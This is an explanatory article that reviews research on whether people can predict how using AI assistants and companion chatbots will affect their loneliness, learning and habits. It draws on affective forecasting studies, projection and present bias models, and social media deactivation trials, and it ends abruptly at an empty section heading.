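# Can users predict how relying on AI assistants will change them?

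## What would it take to show that users can or cannot predict the effects?

People use AI assistants, computer programs that converse in ordinary language, for office work, looking things up, company, help with studying and advice about their lives. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the weekly users of ChatGPT, the best-known assistant, at over 900 million. Anyone who starts using an assistant is partly guessing what will come of it. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting, and they have tested it for decades on events such as exam results and elections. Tests of people's forecasts about AI assistants are much newer, and most of the long studies of AI use never asked participants for a forecast.

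Hanna, a hypothetical nursing student, has moved to a city where she knows nobody and is about to subscribe to a chatbot. She plans to talk to it every evening, revise pharmacology with it, and ask it whether she should make up with a former flatmate. She expects to feel less lonely by the end of term and to do better in the exam. She thinks she will spend about half an hour a day on it and keep taking anything serious to her sister.

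### Four kinds of forecast

Hanna has made four predictions, and she could easily be right about one and wrong about another. Her prediction that she will feel less lonely is about her feelings, while her prediction about the exam is about what she can do without the chatbot. An essay she wrote with its help would be poor evidence of that ability, which is why Contractor and Reyes had students write a second essay and take a second test a week later without AI.

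A user who expects to spend half an hour a day with an assistant is predicting how much she will use it. This is the easiest of her predictions to check, because the provider keeps a log. Her other predictions depend on it. If she ends up spending two hours a day, she made them with a different amount of use in mind.

Hanna's remark about her sister is a forecast about what she will want. What people want can change quickly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that 70.1% of people who had spent five minutes discussing their emotions with an AI chose an AI for such talks in future, compared with 45.5% of people who had talked to a human. That comparison measures a shift in what people want but doesn't show whether anyone predicted it. A wrong forecast of this kind is also hard to interpret. If Hanna comes to prefer the chatbot to her sister and is content with that,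 her forecast will have been wrong, but she won't necessarily be worse off.

### Forecast error

Hanna believes that the chatbot will make a difference, so testing her belief means measuring that difference. Forecast error is the predicted effect of using something minus its actual effect compared with not using it.

Suppose Hanna fills in a 100-point loneliness scale and predicts that her score will fall by 5 points over the term. It falls by 6. She will probably feel that she called it correctly. But a comparison group of similar students, who had no chatbot, also became less lonely as they settled in, and their scores fell by 4. The arithmetic is then:

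- effect of the chatbot: 6 − 4 = 2 points
- forecast error: 5 − 2 = 3 points

Hanna missed the change by a single point, and she predicted an effect two and a half times as large as the real one.

Loneliness can realistically fall in a comparison group too. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked some people to talk to a companion chatbot (one built to act as a friend) for 15 minutes a day for a week, and asked others only to report their loneliness each day. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups. The researchers suspect that a daily question about people's feelings may have come across as caring. Anyone who had followed only the chatbot users would have attributed that whole decline to the chatbot.

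The sum above is right only if Hanna expected no change without the chatbot. If she expected to become 4 points less lonely anyway, she predicted an effect of only 1 point and underestimated the chatbot's effect. A researcher therefore has to ask her to predict her loneliness both with the chatbot and without it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 600 people predicted how much time and effort a task would take them alone and with assistance, and a separately recruited sample did the tasks.

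Another limit is that nobody can observe the term Hanna would have had without the chatbot. The comparison group gives only an average, so researchers can calculate forecast error properly for groups but only roughly for one person.

"Accurate" can also mean more than one thing. If a hundred students all predict much more relief than they get, but those who predict more also get more, their average error is large even though their forecasts rank them correctly. Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalyzed 16 studies with 1,074 people and found that forecasters were better at this kind of ranking than their average errors implied, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* As a use for ranking, Gosling gives the example of a clinic that wants to know which patients will take bad news hardest. The size of the error matters more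 to Hanna, who is deciding whether to pay for a subscription. The 16 studies also compared predicted feelings with later feelings, which in her case means comparing the 5 with the 6, not with the 2.

### What a full test has to measure

A full test of Hanna's forecast has four parts. A researcher records Hanna's prediction before she starts using the chatbot. Hanna then uses it for a substantial period, and the researcher measures her loneliness at the start and end. Afterwards, Hanna says how she thinks the chatbot affected her. Similar people who don't use the chatbot answer the same questions on the same dates.

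Users have to make their predictions before they start relying on AI, because experience changes the answer. Contractor and Reyes asked students at the end of their experiment how much AI had raised their test scores, or would have raised them. Students who had used AI came close to the measured effect, and students who had not used it guessed too high. Neither result shows what students would have predicted beforehand, since the AI users were judging an experience they had already had and the others were guessing about one they had missed.

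The questions before and after also have to match. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) pairs "I think that I will find this chatbot useful" with "I found this chatbot useful". But when the questions match, people lose track of which one they are answering. In a single-session experiment, De Freitas and colleagues collected forecasts, gave people 15 minutes with a chatbot, a person, YouTube or nothing, and then repeated the questions. They excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, and about three-quarters of the failures came from a question about whether they had been predicting feelings or reporting them. The results held when the researchers included these people. In the week-long experiment, the forecasts came from a separate group who only imagined using the chatbot, so readers can compare averages but can't tell which individuals predicted well.

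Asking users whether they are satisfied would be much easier, but it would not measure the effects. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) points out that satisfaction is a judgment of quality, whereas an effect is a comparison with how the person would have fared without the program. The economists examined experiments on three American labor-market programs whose organizers had also asked participants some version of whether the program had helped. In two of the experiments, the answers had essentially no relation to the estimated effects. In the third, there was a modest relation, mainly among older participants, and the economists suspect that a better-worded question explains it.

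In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox show that participants' answers in one of these programs were still related to how much service they had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had changed since the start. Hanna would be reasoning the same way if she gave the chatbot credit for all 6 points.

Even sincere testimonials can mislead. From 1939 to 1945, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study gave counselors to boys in two Massachusetts cities to try to keep them out of trouble. The investigators matched the boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair got a counselor. When researchers found the men about thirty years later, their memories of the counselors were "overwhelmingly positive", as the lead researcher's son recalls in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*. Yet the men who had had counselors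 were more likely than the others to show symptoms of alcoholism, to have signs of mental illness and to have died before 35, according to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*. The men could have been sincere, because they had no way to know how their lives would have gone without a counselor.

App store reviews also have a selection problem, because reviewers chose the app and then chose to write about it. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion app reviews mentioning loneliness had higher star ratings, but they warn that lonely people may just rate more generously.

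### Study designs and what they show about cause

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them comes from either the condition or luck. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck would plausibly produce. No other design gives such strong evidence about cause. However, a trial only shows the effect of the use that researchers assigned. Someone paid to chat with an AI companion for a week may respond differently from someone who went looking for one.

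A trial that introduces people to AI can only show what happens to new adopters, and people who have never used AI are getting scarce. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with a browser extension to block the sites. They included the one-day group partly to limit demand effects, which arise when participants give the answers they think researchers want.

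Deactivation experiments measure the effect of stopping, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. For example, someone who has let friendships lapse over two years of use won't get them back in two weeks. These experiments also leave out anyone who refuses to stop. Zhao and colleagues could enroll only people who would accept $40 a week to abstain. About 86% of their fourteen-day group finished the two weeks of surveys, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Uneven dropout can bias a comparison, although the researchers adjusted for it. They also report only outcomes, without any forecasts to compare them with.

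In a panel study, researchers question the same people repeatedly over months or years without assigning them to groups. This shows the order of events, such as whether Hanna's loneliness rose before or after her use did. It also lets researchers compare each person with her own past, which rules out stable traits such as shyness as explanations. But a bereavement or a lost job can raise loneliness and chatbot use together, so a panel gives suggestive evidence about cause at best. If researchers also asked people at the start to forecast how they would change, they could check those predictions against the actual change, the 5 against the 6, but they would still lack a sound estimate of the effect.

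A one-off survey can show who uses an assistant and what they think of it, but not whether using it changed them. De Freitas and colleagues cite a survey by Maples and colleagues of students who used the companion app Replika, who were lonelier than the average student. The app may have made them lonely, but it's equally possible that lonely students sought it out.

### Size and duration

Points on a loneliness scale and marks in an exam have no common unit, so researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. The result is an effect size, written d. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who got the treatment do better than the average person who did not. With no effect, the figure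 would be 50%. In the week-long companion experiment, a drop of just under 6 points on a 100-point scale gave a d of 0.20. With the same standard deviation, Hanna's 2-point effect is about 0.07.

Effects that small are very hard to detect. As a rule of thumb, a simple trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of size d. That is roughly 180 per group for a d of 0.3, the size Zhao and colleagues planned for, and more than 3,000 for a d of 0.07. Measuring the same people repeatedly reduces the number needed. Still, a null result, meaning no statistically reliable difference, often does not rule out an effect of the size users care about.

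Studies need to distinguish momentary loneliness from lasting loneliness. Momentary loneliness is how lonely a person feels right now, and nearly everyone feels it from time to time. Lasting loneliness persists for weeks or months, and when chronic it is associated with depression, anxiety and poor physical health. Researchers who ask people how they feel before and after a 15-minute chat are measuring the momentary kind. Hanna could begin every evening at 40 points on a loneliness scale, finish her chat at 34, and be back at 40 the next day. She would be right each time that the chatbot helps, but she would be as lonely at the end of term as at the start. She could even be lonelier if the chats replaced evenings when she might have met people.

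A null result from a short trial also doesn't rule out a later effect. An effect that grew by 0.005 standard deviations a week would reach 0.02 after four weeks, too small for almost any trial to detect, and about 0.5 after two years. Real effects seldom grow so steadily, and some fade as the novelty wears off, but four weeks of data aren't enough to distinguish these cases. In the deactivation experiment, differences in people's sense of competence and autonomy were absent at the end of the two weeks but appeared two weeks later.

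The Cambridge-Somerville crime prevention program is an extreme example of how findings can change between follow-ups. Researchers who compared the treated and untreated boys in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime, but a follow-up in the late 1970s found harms. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, traced deaths up to 2017 and found no significant difference in mortality between the groups at any age they examined.

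Few researchers will be able to follow randomized groups of AI users for anywhere near that long. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues offered, paying their 306 fourteen-day participants to avoid AI for a year would cost about $636,000.

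## How well do people forecast their own feelings and habits?

The psychologists Wilson and Gilbert (2003) divide an affective forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People usually get the first part right, according to *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing. Most known errors concern strength and duration. Hanna can probably tell that a friendly evening chat will be pleasant. She also expects these chats to leave her less lonely in three months, which is much harder to predict.

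### Overestimating the effect of events

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked 571 students at the University of Texas how happy they were in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had never been through a break-up rated themselves 5.27 on average and predicted that they would be at 3.89 two months after one, a drop of about 1.4 points. Students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42, so they were no less happy than the students who had never had a break-up.

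The break-up study compares one group's forecasts with another group's feelings, and the groups may differ. People who dread break-ups may have fewer of them, and some of those who had been through one had presumably wanted to leave. The researchers therefore studied tenure, a permanent university post that almost all assistant professors want. Assistant professors predicted that their happiness would average 3.42 in the five years after being refused tenure. People who had been refused it in the past five years reported 4.71. Psychologists often cite this result, but the second figure comes from only seven people.

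A later experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because the same people made the forecasts and had the experience. Female students applied for a $25 job trying out products by answering questions into a microphone. A randomly chosen half believed that one business student would decide, based on questions that had little to do with the job. The other half believed that three business students would hear answers to relevant questions and would reject an applicant only if all three independently found her unfit. All the applicants then received a rejection letter.

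The women had predicted that a rejection would lower their happiness by about 2 points on a ten-point scale. They predicted about the same drop whether a single judge or a panel made the decision, both for the moment they heard the news and for ten minutes later. Their happiness fell by only 0.4 to 0.7 points at first. Ten minutes later, the women with a single judge had returned to their starting level, while the women with the panel were 1.3 points below theirs. The verdict of one person who asked irrelevant questions is easy to dismiss, and the women had not taken that into account.

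Gilbert and colleagues compare this kind of rationalizing to an immune system and call people's failure to anticipate it immune neglect. The experiment was small, with only 39 women both predicting and reporting their feelings. The test of the full pattern fell short of statistical significance, although the narrower comparisons the researchers had planned came out as expected. Another group, who made no predictions, felt much the same after the rejection, so asking for a forecast did not seem to change how people felt. That is useful to know for anyone planning to ask AI users for forecasts.

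Immune neglect applies only to bad events, since people don't try to explain away good ones. In the first three studies, people's forecasts about good events were nearly right on average. For instance, single students predicted a happiness rating of 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships gave ratings of 5.7 to 5.9.

Focalism can distort forecasts about good events as well. Someone imagining an event thinks about little else, and forgets how much else will be going on when it comes. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) found that college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness over the following days, in large part because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Fans who first wrote a diary of how they would spend those days made predictions that were less extreme, but still somewhat too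 extreme.

Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings impact bias. In Hanna's case, the more likely cause is focalism. When she imagines the end of term, she thinks about the chatbot and leaves out her hospital placement, the other students on her course and the cold she will have in November, all of which would affect how lonely she is with or without the chatbot.

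### The dispute over how researchers ask

In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) attribute part of the impact bias to how the questionnaires are worded. In a typical study, researchers tell people to imagine that their candidate has won an election, then ask how happy they will feel in general. After the election, the researchers ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the election. People who have just pictured a victory may reasonably take the first question to be about the victory, so they predict how happy they will feel about it but later report how happy they are in general.

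The psychologists tested this on 394 students who had a favorite in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. A few days after he won, a random half reported how happy they were in general. Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted, with an effect size of 0.48, and John McCain's supporters were much happier than they had predicted, with an effect size of 1.44. The other half reported how happy they were about Obama's election. In this half, McCain's supporters had predicted their happiness accurately, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.30 for the question about happiness in general and 0.89 for the question about the election.

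Levine and colleagues also asked other students how they had interpreted the general forecasting question. At least three-quarters said it was about how they would feel about the election.

In a study of exam grades, students predicted their happiness more accurately when the questions were clearer. Students who did worse than they had hoped had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 but later reported 6.36. Other students, who had first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their mood, predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error about two-thirds smaller.

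These students also predicted their feelings about the grade almost exactly. They predicted the grade itself very poorly. In the whole sample, 60% expected a grade in the A range and 18% got one. Hanna may likewise know quite well how she would feel about failing pharmacology but have little idea how likely she is to fail.

Levine and colleagues pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants. In studies that asked a general question after a delay, people had overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.80 standard deviations. In studies that asked about the event right after it happened, the average error was close to zero. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis omitted many studies that contradicted it, used a faulty classification, miscoded some studies and pooled conditions meant to have opposite effects. When they recalculated the average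 error for specific, immediate questions, it was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

Researchers debating the impact bias disagree partly over what counts as an immediate report of feelings. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) asked 94 people how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death. The average forecast was 4.92 out of 9. Other people read the article and answered straight away, averaging 4.33, and the difference from the forecast could be due to chance. People who read it and then watched a neutral video for two minutes before answering averaged only 2.93. Even a short task between the event and the question can therefore make a study find a much larger impact bias.

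The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, and that focalism is one reason. Wilson and Gilbert's objections weaken the pooled analysis most, because its result for specific questions rests on few studies and depends heavily on how they are coded. The election and exam experiments don't rely on the pooled analysis. Wilson and Gilbert proposed other explanations for those experiments too, including focalism, but Levine and colleagues say their new analyses rule these out.

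The dispute suggests that Hanna can more accurately predict how a conversation will feel than how lonely she will be at the end of term. A researcher would have to tell her which of the two to forecast, because "How lonely will you feel once you have the chatbot?" could mean either.

### Underestimating conversation

People sometimes make the opposite error about conversation, which is close to what a chatbot offers. *Mom was wrong*, from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, describes nine experiments by Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder. In the best-known ones, train and bus commuters talked to a stranger, sat in solitude or did whatever they normally did. Those who talked to someone reported the most pleasant journeys, but people who only predicted how the journeys would feel expected solitude to be better.

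The commuters also underestimated how many strangers would be willing to talk. They expected about 40%, according to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*, but everyone they approached was willing.

*Hello, stranger?* (2021) only partly replicated this result in London. As before, commuters who talked to strangers had better journeys than the rest, but this time commuters had predicted that they would. They were worried about starting the conversation. This suggests that some people read their phones even though they know they like company.

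*Overly shallow* (Kardas, Kumar and Epley, 2021) compared people's forecasts of deeper conversations with how the conversations went. Strangers found the conversations less awkward than they had expected, and came away happier. They had underestimated how much the other person would care about what they said. People who talked to close friends, relatives or partners made more accurate forecasts, presumably because they already knew that the other person cared. "Undersociality" is psychologists' term for the general tendency to be less sociable than would be good for one's wellbeing.

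*Expectations and experiences of screen time, social interaction, and solitude* (Leckfor, Wood and colleagues, 2023) compared how people expected to feel during three activities with how others felt doing them. The researchers asked 314 people on a university campus to imagine talking to a stranger, using their phone and sitting alone, for seven minutes each. A separate sample of 210 students did the three activities. On a 100-point scale of positive feelings, the forecasters gave conversation 52 and the phone 33, while the students who did the activities gave them 61 and 42. The forecasters were right that conversation would be more enjoyable than the phone, although the researchers had suspected they would expect the opposite. They also seem to have been too pessimistic about both activities, but some of the gap could come from differences between the samples.

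In a follow-up, Leckfor and colleagues had 107 people talk to a stranger, text, browse social media, watch television and sit alone. Positive feelings averaged 52 points beforehand, 58 after the conversation, 48 after texting and 44 after social media. Yet when participants ranked the activities by preference, they put conversation below texting. They had already tried both, so a bad forecast can't be the whole explanation. People may care about things other than their mood, or they may prefer what takes less effort.

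### How people misjudge a habit

A break-up or a train journey is a single event, but Hanna plans to talk to the chatbot every evening, and by December she will have changed as a user. Economists have modeled two ways such plans go wrong.

Projection bias is the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present tastes more than they will. Happier Lives Institute lists it among the main forecasting errors. A familiar case is the person who goes to the supermarket hungry and buys too much. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, write the prediction as a weighted average:

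predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Utility, u, measures how much a person values something. Here c is what she will be doing, s is her state when she does it, and s′ is her state now. The state can be how hungry she is or how strong a habit is. The size of the bias is α. If α is 0, she predicts her future tastes perfectly, and if α is 1, she assumes they will be the same as they are today.

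Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. The standard formula values a course of action as

u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is today's utility and u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities of the following days. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which is close to 1 from one day to the next. The factor β is an extra discount on everything that isn't today, and for a present-biased person it is less than 1.

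This makes people inconsistent. Suppose that on Sunday Hanna plans how long to chat on Tuesday. Tuesday's pleasure and Wednesday's tiredness are both in the future, so β shrinks both equally and doesn't affect her plan. On Tuesday, β shrinks only the tiredness, so she stays up later than she meant to. An aware person foresees this and a naive person doesn't, but many people are probably in between, expecting some temptation but underestimating it.

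An example with invented numbers shows how the two biases combine. In September, the first minute of chatting each evening is worth 40 points to Hanna, and each further minute is worth one point less. Each minute also loses her 20 points the next day, through missed sleep and revision. Planning ahead with her September tastes, she would want to stop after 20 minutes, when another minute would bring her only the 20 points it loses her. By December, after months of chatting every evening, the starting value has risen to 80.

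Let α be 0.75, β 0.5 and δ 1. In September, Hanna predicts that the starting value in December will be 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 points. Her forecast then depends on whether she also foresees her present bias, which halves the weight of the next day's cost:

| Hanna in December | Starting value of a minute | Weight of the next-day cost | Minutes each evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her forecast, if she is naive | 50 | 20 | 30 |
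| Her forecast, if she is aware of her present bias | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| What she does | 80 | 10 | 70 |

Hanna's naive forecast when she subscribed was 30 minutes, but she ends up at 70. If she had predicted her December tastes correctly and missed only her present bias, she would have forecast 60 minutes. Projection bias therefore accounts for 30 of the 40 minutes of error. Knowing that she is bad at stopping would improve her forecast by only 10 minutes. With other numbers, present bias could matter more.

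The last 10 of Hanna's extra minutes are a lapse by her own standards, because even with her December tastes, she would want to stop after 60 minutes if she decided the day before. She has come to value the 30 minutes before that. Whether those 30 are a mistake depends on whether her September or December tastes should count, which the formulas can't determine.

### Evidence from social media

The closest evidence from an established technology comes from social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, which users spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with a control group, but the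 study did not test whether anyone could forecast that change.

The economists also asked users how much money they would want to stay off Facebook. Before the trial, a typical user wanted about $100 for four weeks. At the end, the people who had stayed off it asked for less money than the control group, who had kept using it, to stay off it after the trial. Several weeks later, the people who had stayed off were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

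There are at least two explanations for the lower price. People may have expected to miss Facebook more than they did, so their first price was based on a bad forecast. Or their habit may have weakened, in which case the first price could have been right for someone who still had the habit. The trial can't fully separate these explanations, but either one makes it harder to infer a product's value from how much its current users would pay to keep it.

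Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, did collect forecasts. They tracked the phones of about 2,000 Americans and paid a random group to cut down on social media and a few similar apps for three weeks. This group used the apps almost an hour less per day during those weeks, and about 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments stopped. The reduction would not have outlasted the payments unless using the apps today made people want to use them tomorrow.

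Before each period, people in the control group predicted how much they would use the apps. On average, they underestimated their use by only a few minutes a day, much less than Hanna's 40. But they had used these apps for years and could simply predict more of the same, whereas a new user has no past use to go by.

Someone who wants to use an app less next month has a reason to start cutting down now, because the habit will be weaker by then. The people who knew that payments were coming made little effort to cut down in advance, even though they predicted fairly well that the payments would have a lasting effect. The economists therefore describe them as inattentive to habit formation, meaning that they don't act on it even when they can predict it. Using a model fitted to these results, the economists estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

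A much larger deactivation experiment suggests that leaving Facebook or Instagram has small emotional effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. Some stayed off the platform for six weeks, while the control group stayed off for only the first week. Six weeks without Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. The study did not compare these effects with users' forecasts.

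With an effect of 0.06, about 52% of the people who gave up Facebook would feel better than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if quitting had no effect. No user could detect a change that small in her own life. A user who predicted that quitting would make no difference would be almost right about the average, although some people may well gain or lose much more. The effect still matters to a society in which hundreds of millions of people use Facebook.

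### What to expect with AI

Break-ups, train journeys and Facebook are only loosely comparable to an AI assistant, so these findings can only suggest hypotheses. One is that people who have never confided in a chatbot will underestimate how comforting it is in the moment. The conversations in Epley's experiments went better than people expected largely because the other person turned out to be interested. A chatbot is built to respond to whatever the user says, and a newcomer who thinks of it as a search engine probably doesn't expect that to feel like interest. However, the fear of a snub that keeps commuters silent may hardly arise with a machine, and if so, newcomers would be less pessimistic to begin with.

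That hypothesis is about the conversation itself. Focalism suggests the opposite error in forecasts about the end of term. Hanna may enjoy her first evening with the chatbot more than she expected and still overestimate how much it will have eased her loneliness by December. A study that tested only one of these forecasts could make her look too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on which one it tested.

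People will probably also underestimate how much they'll use an assistant, especially at the beginning. Hanna's forecast of half an hour a day looks the least reliable. The error should shrink with experience, as it seems to have done for the phone users. It should also be smaller for an assistant that someone uses only for her tax return, because she has little reason to come back once the return is done.

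Slow side effects are the easiest to leave out of a forecast. When Hanna imagines an evening with the chatbot, she doesn't also imagine the evening she would otherwise have had, or the drug doses she would have had to work out for herself. She may not notice these losses later, either. Happier Lives Institute's review includes the region-beta paradox, in which intense feelings can fade faster than mild ones. The usual explanation is that people do something about severe distress but put up with mild distress. Hanna might go to a student society after a sudden bout of loneliness, but she might do nothing about a slight and gradual loss of company.

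If users are thinking about a particular harm, however, the impact bias suggests that they may exaggerate how bad it will feel. A student who has read a dozen articles about AI and failing memories could worry far too much about her memory and fail to notice that she hasn't studied with anyone since October.

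## Do people know in advance how an AI companion will make them feel?

On average, people seem to expect less comfort from a short chat with an AI companion than they get. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments by De Freitas and colleagues that compared forecasts with reported feelings. These are Studies 3 and 4 in the 2024 preprint, but Studies 2 and 3 in the 2026 *Journal of Consumer Research* version.

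### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In the first experiment, from April 2023, participants spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, another participant or YouTube, or sat alone doing nothing. A fifth group talked to the chatbot after the researchers told them it was a person. Everyone predicted beforehand whether they would feel more or less lonely, and more or less connected, then answered the same questions at the end. The researchers combined the loneliness and connection ratings into a 100-point scale, where 50 means no change and lower scores mean less lonely.

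| Activity | People | Expected | Actual | Expected minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 43.56 | 34.46 | 9.10 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 37.72 | 25.64 | 12.08 |
| Another person | 46 | 36.32 | 32.91 | 3.41 |
| YouTube | 37 | 45.05 | 36.81 | 8.24 |
| Nothing | 58 | 61.18 | 63.71 | −2.53 |

The differences were statistically significant for YouTube and the two chatbot groups, but not for the other two. People underestimated YouTube's effect by nearly as much as the chatbot's, so the error wasn't limited to AI. Perhaps people expect almost any 15-minute activity assigned in a paid study to be duller than it is.

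The forecast error depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The average forecast was that the chatbot would leave people 17.6 points less lonely than doing nothing would. The actual difference was 29.3 points, so the forecast was almost 12 points too low. Compared with watching YouTube, the forecasts implied an advantage of 1.5 points, close to the actual 2.4. For someone who would otherwise spend the evening watching videos, the comparison with YouTube is more relevant.

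Participants also rated their current loneliness on a separate scale before and after the 15 minutes. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 in the chatbot group and from 38.4 to 31.3 in the group who talked to a person. It rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. In the YouTube group it fell by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. YouTube therefore exceeded expectations without clearly reducing loneliness.

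The experiment doesn't show that people forecast conversations with humans more accurately than conversations with a chatbot. Only 46 people were in the human conversation group, so their average error could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points too optimistic to 11 points too pessimistic. That range includes the average error for the chatbot, which was 9 points too pessimistic. The earlier research on undersociality did find that people underestimate conversations with strangers.

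The fifth group thought they were about to talk to a human, and their average forecast was close to that of the people who did. Yet they underestimated the conversation by 12 points. If low expectations of AI were the whole explanation, their error should have been no larger than the human group's. However, the researchers kept only the 37% who still believed at the end that they had talked to a person, and the chat may have gone unusually well for them.

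Excluding about half of the recruits did not change the result, and the researchers replicated the underestimate for chatbots in a supplementary study. The small groups and the age of the technology are more serious weaknesses. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, a language model now several generations old.

### Seven days of chats

In the second experiment, from April 2024, 246 people saw a screenshot of the companion app and imagined using it for 15 minutes a day for a week. For each day, they predicted how lonely they would be before and after the chat. Another 314 people completed all seven chats, using a newer version of the app that ran on GPT-4 and could draw on earlier conversations. The forecasters predicted that a chat would reduce their loneliness by 4.37 points on average, and the users reported an average drop of 5.91.

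It's doubtful whether this difference is real. The researchers had expected people to underestimate the chatbot on the first day, but the difference was not significant on that day or any other. They then fitted a model to the whole week's data, allowing for each person having answered seven times, and again found no significant difference between forecasters and users (p = 0.174, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six).

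Only a simple comparison of all the days together gave a significant result (p = 0.003). That test appears to have treated about 3,900 daily answers as if each came from a different person. But someone who gets a big lift from Monday's chat will probably get one on Tuesday too, so seven answers from one person give less information than one answer each from seven people. The model that accounts for this is more reliable, and its result is compatible with the forecasters being right on average.

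Even if the underestimate is real, 1.5 points on a 100-point scale would hardly matter to a user. The forecasts shrank slightly over the week, at about the same rate as the actual relief. About 23% of the users dropped out before the end, and if the chats had helped them least, the remaining users' average would be too high. The reported results are similar with the dropouts included.

The experiment also tested only predictions of relief right after a chat, not predictions of lasting loneliness. De Freitas (2026) writes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the benefit did not accumulate from session to session. In a trial reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik), 28 days of personal conversations with AI made people lonelier.

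### Did ChatGPT raise expectations?

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have expected more of chatbots in the second experiment because ChatGPT had become so popular. That is plausible, but their figures don't support it, since 66% of participants in the first experiment had experience with chatbots, compared with 36% in the second. Still, people can hear about ChatGPT without using it, and the two samples came from different recruitment platforms.

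Expectations may not have risen at all. Participants in the first experiment predicted whether they would feel more or less lonely, while those in the second predicted two separate loneliness scores, so the forecasts aren't comparable. The first experiment also compared each person's forecast with their own experience, while the second compared separate groups, which makes an error of the same size harder to detect.

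Newer data provide a better test of whether familiarity has corrected people's expectations, and they show that those expectations were still inaccurate in 2025 and 2026. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports two experiments, one in autumn 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and one in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and rated how supportive and how judgmental an AI and a human stranger would be about it. They then discussed it with one or the other for five minutes and rated that partner on the same questions.

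The 529 people who talked to an AI found it much more supportive (d = 0.91) and less judgmental (d = 0.50) than they had expected. This was true even of those who had said beforehand they would rather talk to an AI. So someone like Hanna, who is keen enough to subscribe, may still underestimate how supportive a chat will feel.

Human partners were much less judgmental than people had feared (d = 1.02), but no more supportive than expected. Participants who had wanted a human and got one were somewhat disappointed by the support (d = 0.38). So people probably don't just give higher ratings after any friendly chat. The human partners were other participants told to be supportive, though, and a close friend might have done better.

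People's choices partly predicted what they would enjoy. Among those who talked to the AI, people who had asked for it enjoyed the conversation more than people who hadn't, although an automated analysis found that the AI's replies were no more empathic towards them. They may have known what would suit them. They may also have enjoyed it more because they got the partner they wanted, but getting that choice made no detectable difference to how much people enjoyed talking to a human.

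### Expecting little empathy

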